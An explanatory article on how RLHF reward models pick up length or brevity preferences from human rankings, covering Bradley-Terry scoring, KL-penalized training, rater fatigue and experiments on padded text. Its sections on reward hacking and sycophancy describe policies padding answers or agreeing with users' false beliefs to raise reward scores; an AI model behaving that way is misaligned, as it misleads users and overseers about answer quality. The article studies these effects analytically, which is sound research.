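# How Reward Models Learn Length and Brevity Preferences from Human Rankings

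## How human rankings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare answers to the same prompt. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons so that it gives any answer a single score. They then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce answers that score well. The method is useful because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

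Comparisons reflect raters' habits as well as their judgments of quality. If raters favor longer answers more than the content justifies (a length bias), the reward model can learn this preference, and the policy can then increase its reward by writing at length. The opposite preference, a brevity bias, would have the reverse effect. Tired raters may plausibly drift towards whichever answer is quicker to read, but there is little direct evidence for this, and most of the research concerns length bias.

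### A rater chooses

Much of the standard method goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors. It then collected rankings, fitted a reward model to them and trained the language model to score highly on that reward model.

In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives two answers to a question about the capital of France: "Paris." and "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The rater in the example picks the longer one. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair, and the reward model learns only from such pairs.

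OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so a single ranking could yield 6 to 36 pairs. Other developers ask raters how much better the winner is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, though Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers still reduce these grades to a binary signal before training a reward model. The winning answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. To save money, OpenAI had a single rater label most of its comparisons. Where it did check raters against each other, they agreed about 73% of the time.

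### The reward model turns choices into scores

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer engineers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the long Paris answer scores 1.5 and the short one 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater would pick the long answer about 73 times in 100. If the gap were 0, the prediction would be 50 times in 100, and if it were 3, about 95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap. A reward score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another answer's score.

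Training adjusts the reward model until the total penalty over all pairs is small, where the penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the long answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the short one, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

Very few answers come up twice, so the reward model has to use features that answers share to predict choices between answers that no rater has ranked. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features and fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If one of those features tracks length, the sign of its weight comes entirely from the data, because the formula is symmetric. The weight is positive if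 longer answers win more often than the other features can account for, and negative if they lose more often.

### The policy trains against the scores

In the last stage the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. Left to itself this would go too far, so the objective has two terms:

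maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy now gives an answer and the probability it gave at the start. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. The coefficient β sets how heavily drift is penalized, and a smaller β allows more of it; Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. (Liu and colleagues write τ for this coefficient, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write λ.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty is there to keep the policy writing the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

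The objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose the starting policy gives the short Paris answer 80% of the time and the long one 20%, with the same reward gap of 1. The long answer's share rises to 40% at β = 1 and to 97% at β = 0.2, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases. Because the weighting is exponential, even a small shift in the labels can lead to a larger shift in the policy's answers.

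Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without any training. The policy draws n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives its drift as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000. Only the order of the scores matters, so with the starting policy above, best-of-16 returns the long Paris answer 97% of the time, even if it scores only slightly higher than the short one.

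Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. The exact solution gives the ideal policy in terms of the reward, and DPO inverts it to give the reward in terms of the ideal policy. The reward is then β times the log of the probability ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward, so the extra term cancels. DPO can therefore model the rater's choice using the policy's own probabilities, and engineers can fit the policy directly to preference pairs. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO has become a standard alternative for open-weight models. It still learns from the same labels, so any bias in them passes to the policy without going through a separate reward model.

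### Reward hacking

The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Under that proxy, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would get twice as much out of the second plan. A policy is also reward hacking when it pads its Paris answer with a third clause about the Seine because the reward model scores longer answers higher.

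A proxy fails Skalse and colleagues' strict formal test if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, and nearly every proxy of interest fails. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects that standard as too restrictive. Over-optimization is narrower than reward hacking. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it as the regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Padding that neither helps nor harms readers would be reward hacking but not yet over-optimization.

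Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized against a small model, the gold score first rose and then fell. The KL penalty didn't change that curve. In their setup it acted like stopping training early, which suggests that β limits how far a policy can exploit a flaw but doesn't fix the flaw. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same problem with best-of-n sampling, and it is worse when labels are noisy or scarce.

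More comparisons increase the achievable gain in true reward, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues show that the gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. KL divergence beyond about log M adds no further gain and risks over-optimization, and collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that limit by only about 2.3. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model standing in for raters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In both studies, the stand-in model's scores define the true reward, so if that model were biased toward length, longer answers would count as better.

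### A choice without its reason

Liu and colleagues discuss a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a current source. The user preferred the second answer, which is correct and about fifteen times as long. The user may have preferred it because it gave the right name, because it was cautious, or because it was fuller. The preference pair is the same whatever the reason, and so is the penalty that trains the reward model.

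*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes preference feedback as a very sparse signal that conveys little about the reasoning behind it. Pairs that set a short correct answer against a long wrong one could show whether raters preferred accuracy or length. If a dataset has few such pairs, a reward model that weights accuracy and one that weights length will fit it about equally well. The difference appears later, once the policy starts producing long answers that are wrong or empty.

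A reward model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a critique of both answers before choosing one. Across several leading models, 20% to 30% of the correct choices came with critiques that were flawed when compared with human ones. This mismatch was very rare on mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible outcomes, since a guess is unlikely to produce the right number but picks the better of two answers half the time. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, so its reasons can't be checked this way. Training on people's written critiques as well as their choices improved results, but most existing datasets contain only the choices.

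### Three sources of a length preference

Suppose, then, that a reward model scores longer answers higher. That can come about in three quite different ways.

Raters may prefer longer answers because they want the extra content. Someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap is better off with six steps than with "replace the washer", and Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate feature for this reason. Removing the preference for length would then make answers worse. Researchers sometimes define length as separate from quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) sorts factuality and relevance among the attributes that determine quality, and length and formatting among those that merely correlate with it. That is reasonable for padding but much less so for the extra steps in the tap answer. Even where raters want the content, a reward model that has learned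 to use length as a sign of content will also reward padding.

Length itself may also sway the raters. If two answers contain the same information, a rater may pick one that is twice as long because it looks more thorough. This is length bias in the strict sense. The reward model predicts the raters' choices accurately, and the fault lies in the labels. Hedging may be rewarded in a similar way. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. OpenAI had told its raters to reward epistemic humility. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the raters therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference, but they didn't test this. Experiments are needed to show whether raters favour length when the content stays the same.

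The remaining possibility is that the labels contain little or no length preference, and the reward model exaggerates or creates one. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the case where there is none. The simulated preference depends on content quality alone, but a hidden third factor makes better answers longer, and the fitted model gets a noisy measurement of quality along with the exact length. Ordinary regression then gives length a weight of about 0.53, though its true effect is zero. This weight helps prediction because length carries information about quality that the noisy measurement misses, but it becomes a problem once a policy can add words without adding quality. The simulation is simplified, since it fits numerical ratings rather than choices and the size of the weight depends on the numbers fed in, but it shows that a reward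 model can favor length even when raters don't. In real data, Singhal and colleagues found that preference pairs only slightly skewed towards longer winners produced reward models whose scores tracked length closely. This is consistent with the simulation, but the correlation alone doesn't show that the models rewarded length itself, since the longer answers may also have been better.

Reward models can also learn to prefer shorter answers. Raters may want a plain answer, they may like short answers regardless of content, or the reward model may exaggerate a slight preference for brevity. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that standard reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers on mathematical reasoning. This is weak evidence of a brevity bias, because long solutions tend to go with hard problems, and it is no evidence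 that rater fatigue played a part. Fatigue would be especially hard to detect in a finished dataset, because a rater who skims at the end of a shift and picks the shorter answer leaves the same record as one who reads both carefully and judges the shorter one better.

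## The mathematics of how a small rater bias grows

A single label from a tired rater has little effect. But if enough such labels favor the same side, they change the proportions that the reward model fits, and training can turn a small change there into a large change in what the policy writes.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace how rater state shift, a systematic change in raters' judgments caused by the raters' condition, passes from the labels to the policy. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to favor answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Although that preference is unrelated to brevity, their algebra applies to any feature of an answer, including its length.

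### From labels to scores

Take a type of prompt on which rested raters would pick the shorter answer with probability p0. Suppose that a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in a shifted state, and that the shift raises this probability by δ. Across the whole dataset, the shorter answer then wins at a rate of

(1 − f) × p0 + f × (p0 + δ) = p0 + fδ

The formula already accounts for dilution by other raters through f, the fraction of labels that tired raters make. Adding labels does not dilute the bias further if this fraction stays the same. If tired raters make 20% of the labels, f is 0.2 whether the dataset has a thousand labels or a million.

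To predict that an answer wins with probability p under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model needs a score gap equal to the log-odds, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The shifted labels therefore change the gap by

Δr = logit(p0 + fδ) − logit(p0)

In a hypothetical example of fatigue, rested raters are indifferent to length (p0 = 0.5), while tired raters make a fifth of the labels (f = 0.20) and choose the shorter answer 15 percentage points more often (δ = 0.15). The shorter answer then wins 53% of the time instead of 50%. Since logit(0.53) is about 0.12 and logit(0.5) is 0, the reward model scores shorter answers about 0.12 higher.

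The same shift in choices moves the gap more when raters mostly agree. If rested raters already picked the shorter answer 90% of the time, a shift to 91% would also move the gap by about 0.12.

### From scores to answers

Because the ideal policy weights answers by e^(r/β), the odds of a short answer over a long one change by a factor of exp(Δr/β), compared with a policy trained on rested raters' labels. With Δr = 0.12, the results are:

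| β | Odds of a short answer multiply by | Share of short answers, starting from 50% | Share of short answers, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 15% |
| 0.04 | 20 | 95% | 51% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why 53% appears in the first row. When β is 1 and the starting policy is evenly split, the ideal policy reproduces the raters' proportions exactly. A smaller β exaggerates them. With no penalty, the ideal policy always gives the higher-scoring answer, even if raters split only 51–49 in its favor.

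An even split between two particular answers is unusual, though. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model's starting probabilities usually favored one answer overwhelmingly. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words) and so tends to fall exponentially as the answer gets longer. The table is easier to read as a comparison of all short answers with all long ones. The factor is the same for whole groups, provided every short answer gets the same advantage of 0.12.

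The example also assumes that rested raters don't care about length. If they instead picked the longer answer 55% of the time, the same amount of fatigue would bring that down to 52%. At β = 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of a long answer by about 2.2 instead of 7.4, so the policy would still become wordier, but by less. The two effects would cancel only if a third of the labels came from tired raters. Fatigue can therefore have an effect even when the policy pads its answers, and finding that some raters were tired is not a reason to expect a terse policy.

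### What the ideal policy assumes

At β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the same advantage of 0.12 would multiply the odds by about 400. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a three-point shift in labels, and there are several reasons not to treat it as a forecast.

The formula assumes that the reward model fits the choice rate for each pair exactly. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so it will reproduce some shifts and average out others. A preference that recurs across thousands of prompts is easier to learn than one that appears in a handful. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly argue that an advantage of 0.12 is small for one pair but can become a consistent reward for short answers if it recurs across a whole class of prompts.

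The formula also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward achievable at each level of KL divergence and compared it with what real methods achieved on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of the limit at every level tested, and so did DPO. Best-of-n sampling came close, but at the high end it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt. The exponential formula therefore probably overstates the effect for most trained policies. But a policy that falls short on reward may still drift just as far in length, since length may be one of the easier things for training to change. Engineers also often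 stop training early, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the exaggeration without removing it.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. If engineers halve the rewards before training, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.2, and the factor in the fatigue example falls from 3.3 to 1.8. The table uses the raw Bradley-Terry scale, so its rows don't apply directly to another developer's settings.

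The direction of the effect and its dependence on β hold despite these caveats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the same dependence for reward errors in general. The true reward lost by training on a flawed reward model depends on an exponential of the error divided by β. The loss eventually levels off because a policy's share of short answers can't exceed 100%.

### Random errors and shared errors

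Raters often disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons they had made three days earlier and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each choice were an independent draw, people who picked their usual favorite 80% of the time would repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even this much inconsistency may affect the policy less than a three-point shift towards short answers.

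Suppose that raters press the wrong button at random on 20% of labels. A pair that would have split 70–30 now splits 62–38, while a 50–50 pair stays at 50–50. The score gap shrinks, but the same answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models were fairly robust to randomly flipped labels on every dataset it tested. This is as expected, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so a reward model can become much less confident and still pick the right answer.

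Aouad and colleagues reached a similar result by adding random preference noise to their simulated comparisons. The noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but true reward grew with the number of comparisons along the same kind of curve. The fit was slightly looser, and they suspect that noisy labels fit the curve closely only in larger datasets.

Chance variation shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,000 independent labels from raters who are indifferent to length, the share of wins for the shorter answer typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. With 100,000 labels, it differs by about 0.16 points. A three-point shift caused by fatigue stays at three points in both datasets, so collecting more labels from the same raters makes the reward model's estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

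Raters' errors can also be correlated, because raters often work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate the effect with a standard formula from survey statistics. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, each gives one label, and the correlation within groups is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. The expected shift is still fδ, but the chance error rises to about 7 points, so a three-point shift would be hard to detect, and one week of poor labeling at a single vendor could bias the dataset. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

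A bias can survive averaging even when raters' errors are uncorrelated. Raters who tire on different days in different countries will still produce a bias if tiredness usually shifts their choices in the same direction. The 68% self-agreement rate doesn't show whether this happens, because it would be the same if the reversals went equally in both directions or if nearly all of them went from the longer answer to the shorter.

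### The direction of drift

So far the policy has had only two kinds of answer to choose from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Their subject is sycophancy, which they measure as agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem holds for any bounded feature of an answer. Word count qualifies, since answers have a maximum length. For the ideal policy, and in the notation used here (they write β for its inverse):

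change in average length = Cov(length, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

The covariance and the average are both over answers from the starting policy. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and the right-hand side is approximately Cov(length, r) / β.

Suppose the starting policy writes answers of 50, 100, 150 and 200 words equally often, for an average of 125, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The average rises to 131 words at β = 1 and to 175 at β = 0.1. If the scores are reversed, so that the shortest answer gets 0.3 and the longest gets 0, the average falls by the same amounts, to 119 words at β = 1 and 75 at β = 0.1. Nothing in the mathematics of RLHF favors long answers. Whether the policy makes its answers longer or shorter depends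 only on the sign of the covariance between score and length.

The change in average length also depends on how much the starting policy's answers vary in length. If nearly all of them are about 150 words, the covariance is close to zero, and gentle training won't change the average much, however the reward model scores length.

Under stronger training, the share of long answers can move in the opposite direction from what the average scores suggest. An example from Shapira and colleagues is easily adapted to length. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are long and all of these score 1. Among the short answers, one in twenty is brilliant and scores 3, while the rest score 0. Long answers have the higher average, and at β = 1 their share rises from 50% to 58%. Under the stronger training of β = 0.5, it instead falls from 50% to 26%, because the exponential gives much more weight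 to the few brilliant short answers. The average scores of long and short answers therefore reliably predict the direction of drift only when the training pressure is low.

The overall win rate can also favor one length while the reward model's average scores favor the other. If Bradley-Terry describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, the average score gap between long and short answers equals the average log-odds that the long answer wins, taken over pairs that contain one of each. Suppose 90% of long answers are sensible and beat a short answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% ramble and win only 1% of the time. Long answers then win about 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so the reward model scores them lower on average than short answers.

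Shapira and colleagues also derive a version for best-of-n sampling, which replaces the exponential with a power of each answer's reward rank. They tested the predicted direction on questions in which the user expresses a mistaken belief. Public reward models scored agreement above correction, on average, for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic as n grew, and on the others it made them less so. The reward gaps came from a different model's answers, so the test shows that the direction can carry over between models. The test didn't cover length.

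### When length and quality rise together

The covariance predicts how a policy will respond to a given reward model. It doesn't explain why the reward model scores long answers higher, and rankings may not be enough to determine the reason.

Let the reward be a × quality + b × length. Suppose that in every preference pair the winner is one unit better and one unit longer than the loser. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is σ(a + b), which depends only on the sum of the two weights. A reward model with a = 1 and b = 0 and one with a = 0 and b = 1 therefore fit the data equally well. If the policy later pads an answer by one unit without improving it, the answer's score rises by one point under the second model but doesn't change under the first.

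*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who prefers that a robot pick up the large box, which is the same color in every comparison. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by tracking color and ignoring size. A reason such as "because it picks up the large box" would resolve the ambiguity.

Real data are rarely this extreme, and a weaker correlation makes the effects of length and quality easier to separate. In ordinary regression, if the two have a correlation of 0.95, separating their effects takes about ten times as many observations as it would if they were uncorrelated. More observations don't solve the problem when the model has only a noisy measurement of quality. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* simulates this case, and length receives a weight of 0.53 despite having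 no true effect. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of that weight more precise without moving it toward zero.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, distinguish two channels through which an irrelevant feature can gain weight. In the first, the feature differs on average between winners and losers. In the second, which they call leakage, it correlates with features that matter and inherits some of their predictive power. A rater's habit of picking longer answers would work through the first channel, and the simulated weight of 0.53 is a case of leakage. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, note that both channels are properties of the distribution the comparisons come from, so more comparisons from that distribution won't remove either one. Their analysis covers DPO with a simplified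 policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. Different comparisons can help, such as pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length. If each answer wins half the time, a weight on length makes the predictions worse.

Lamparth and colleagues point out more generally that many reward functions fit the same preference data, however large the sample. Even two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can produce different policies, because RLHF depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

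### Why averaging reward models doesn't help

Engineers sometimes train several reward models and average their scores, hoping the models' mistakes will cancel. This works for mistakes that differ from one model to the next. Suppose each model's score gap between a short and a long answer contains the shared fatigue error of 0.12 plus an independent error of typically about 0.3. Averaging nine models reduces the independent part to 0.1, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.03, but the shared error stays at 0.12 however many models are averaged.

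Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies. As the number of reward models n grows, the true reward of a policy trained on their average score approaches that of a policy trained on their expected score, and the gap shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n. This limit is the best achievable result if the models are right on average, but if they share a bias, it is the true reward of a policy trained on the biased score.

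Engineers often build reward models from the same language model, which can give them similar errors. Splitting the preference data between the reward models doesn't help with rater bias, because each part contains labels from the same tired or length-loving raters. Treating disagreement between the models as a warning sign doesn't help either, because a shared bias shifts their scores in the same direction. Experiments with ensembles show the same limitation, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer their theorem as the explanation. To remove the bias by averaging, engineers would need labels from raters who don't share it or who have the opposite bias.

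### The numbers that theory can't supply

The fatigue example depends entirely on f and δ, whose true values are unknown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the values they use as illustrative. The evidence they cite for strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, and they say direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

The uncertainty matters a great deal because the policy's response is exponential in fδ. Only this product enters the formula, so shifting a fifth of labels by 15 points has the same effect as shifting three-fifths by 5. If the product were 0.003 instead of 0.03, the factor at β = 0.04 would fall from 20 to about 1.35. Raters' tiredness would then change the policy so little that few users would notice, rather than transforming it. Both values of the product seem possible before anyone has measured it.

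A finished dataset gives only the sum p0 + fδ, so a 53% win rate for shorter answers could mean that a fifth of the raters were tired or that all of them were rested and slightly preferred brevity. Telling these apart requires information about the raters, such as how long they had been working when they made each choice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of models' answers for traces of rater state, but they acknowledge it couldn't establish the cause.

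Even the sign of δ is a guess. A tired rater might choose the shorter answer because it is quicker to read, or might stop reading and choose the longer one because it looks more thorough. In the second case, fatigue would add to length bias.

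## Experiments on raters: long answers, short answers and fatigue

We have to study people to learn how strong any length bias is in rested raters, and whether tired raters lean towards short answers or long ones. The evidence on length is reasonably good, though the best experiments come from outside RLHF. The evidence on fatigue is thinner and comes from people doing related jobs, such as rating search results.

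### How often the longer answer wins

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages with the help of Karya, a data company that employs many people from rural and marginalized communities. Raters saw two answers on a smartphone, picked one or called a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Three people judged each of 21,690 pairs, and the majority decided the result.

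The raters slightly preferred longer answers. This preference grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words, then weakened. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and picked the longer answer roughly 60% of the time when the difference was 40 to 100 words. The human preference was a little stronger than GPT-4's. Watts and colleagues capped answers at 300 words and suspect that the very long ones contained gibberish, since language models often write poorly in the languages tested. If they are right, the drop past 100 words mostly reflects the raters' dislike of gibberish rather than their view of length.

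*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Chinese, but with a sharper shift at very large length gaps. Its 29 professional raters compared answers three at a time and could look up facts. They tended to favor the longer answer when the gap was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though Wen and colleagues describe these preferences as not very pronounced.

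Raters favored the longer answer when the gap in length was moderate, but average lengths can give a different impression. In both halves of the test set that Wen and colleagues built from human rankings, chosen answers averaged about 437 characters, while rejected answers averaged 454 in one half and 446 in the other. The rejected averages were presumably higher because some rejected answers were very long. In a separate training set, chosen answers were on average 7 characters longer than rejected ones where people did the labeling and 64 characters longer where GPT-4o did it.

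None of this evidence isolates the effect of length, because the competing answers mostly came from different language models, and a model that writes longer answers may also write better ones. Watts and colleagues noticed that their raters liked friendly, well-formatted answers that explained things with examples, which make answers longer. Longer answers could win 60% of comparisons entirely because they are better. Testing whether length itself sways raters requires changing the length while keeping the content the same.

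### Adding words without adding content

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested the effect of length using reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They made a padded version of ten reviews by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the multiple-choice ratings as sentences. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly gave 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference either the original or the padded version, without telling them that the experiment was about length.

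The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Someone who read the padded version gave a higher score than someone who read the original about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The largest increase, 0.83 points on a five-point scale, was in the rating for whether the review covered everything it should, although the padding covered nothing new. The rating for how well the reviewer understood the paper also rose, by 0.25. The 124 participants who had overseen other reviewers at the conference also scored the padded reviews higher, by 0.39 points overall, but this figure is rough because the group is small.

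If raters of model answers chose padded text 64% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap would be about 0.58, nearly five times the 0.12 in the hypothetical fatigue calculation. It is far from certain that they would, because each reviewer scored one version alone, and repetition might be easier to spot with a tighter text beside it. However, the padding added almost 500 words and still helped, while in *PARIKSHA* the preference for length weakened past 100 words. This contrast fits the suspicion about gibberish, because Goldberg and colleagues' padding was at least fluent.

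Readers also seem to find longer explanations more believable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one experiment, 179 people read explanations of three lengths, each worded to express low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

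Most of these participants lacked the expertise to check the answers, which came from sets in which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. RLHF raters often lack it too. A rater who can't tell whether a tax answer is correct has to rely on other signs, and a full explanation looks knowledgeable. But the participants judged one answer at a time, and a longer explanation can contain real reasoning as well as extra words, so this is weaker evidence about pure padding than the peer-review trial.

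Together, the two experiments make it likely that length influences people directly, but they don't show how much it influences a rater choosing between two answers.

### What raters read

Raters have to read padding to be bored by it. To find out what raters look at, de Langis, Walker and colleagues built the PreferRead dataset from 1,000 preference pairs in Anthropic's public helpfulness data, described in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). They recruited 300 people online and gave each person ten pairs, so that three people judged every pair. The software blurred all the text, and raters moved the mouse over words to reveal them. It logged how long the cursor stayed on each word, ignoring stays under 160 milliseconds.

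Raters often decided before they reached the end of an answer. They rarely skipped words at the start and skipped more near the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in rejected answers and 15.6 in chosen ones. In 54% of trials, they went back to a section they had already left, most often the answer they ended up choosing.

This suggests that the position of padding matters. Filler in the last paragraph does little harm to an answer's ranking, because many raters never read that far. A mistake there may also go unnoticed. But raters can still see how long the answer is, since blurring hides only the words. If length impresses them at all, an ending they haven't read can improve the answer's ranking.

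Filler at the beginning of an answer is riskier than filler at the end because it takes up the part that people read. If an answer opens with two sentences of filler, a rater may reject it before reaching the point. Raters who choose this way would favor answers that put the substance first and the padding last. This is an inference from reading patterns, since De Langis and colleagues didn't vary where the padding was.

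Skipping could also work against long answers. De Langis and colleagues think raters spot a weak answer early and stop reading. But raters who give up on an answer because it is wordy, and reject it for that reason, would produce the same pattern. The recordings show that people read less of the answers they reject, but not whether they stopped reading before or after deciding to reject them.

Not all of this skipping was careless. Raters who agreed with each other had covered 58% of the words, and raters who disagreed had covered 57%. Nobody was likely to reach 100%, since readers barely pause on words like "a" and "the". The mouse interface also slowed raters down, which may have encouraged them to skip more.

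### Whether raters know why they chose

After each choice, PreferRead's raters picked a reason from a short list that included "More Concise". These reasons may not reliably show whether length swayed the raters, because people can be wrong about why they chose something.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between two model answers in each of 20 trials. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants a single answer, told them it was the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. In four of the 20 trials, it was the one they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people reported none. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

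In 21% of the swapped trials, people defended the answer they had rejected, using details that appeared only there. One praised "a clear list of steps" that was missing from the answer they had originally picked. In another 35.5%, people wrote something too vague to fit either answer specifically. In 34.5%, they described the answer they had actually chosen without remarking that a different one was on the screen. These people evidently remembered something of their original preference, so the 91% measures how rarely people objected and probably overstates how much they had forgotten.

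The swap also came after raters had made their real choice, so the experiment doesn't show that any preference labels are wrong, let alone 91% of them. (Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels.) The experiment does make raters' explanations weak evidence of why they chose an answer. A rater who reports choosing an answer because it was thorough, or because it was short, may have come up with that reason afterwards.

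Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels may not record a preference at all. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no opinion but had to give an answer, and another 14 as preferences the rater had formed on the spot from whatever seemed relevant.

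They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to labels in general. In a wider set of 683 near-identical pairs from PRISM, about 20% of the ratings differed by 15 points or more. Inattention is a simpler explanation, though Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. That rules out raters who aren't reading, but tired raters can pass an attention check and still not care much about the difference between two greetings.

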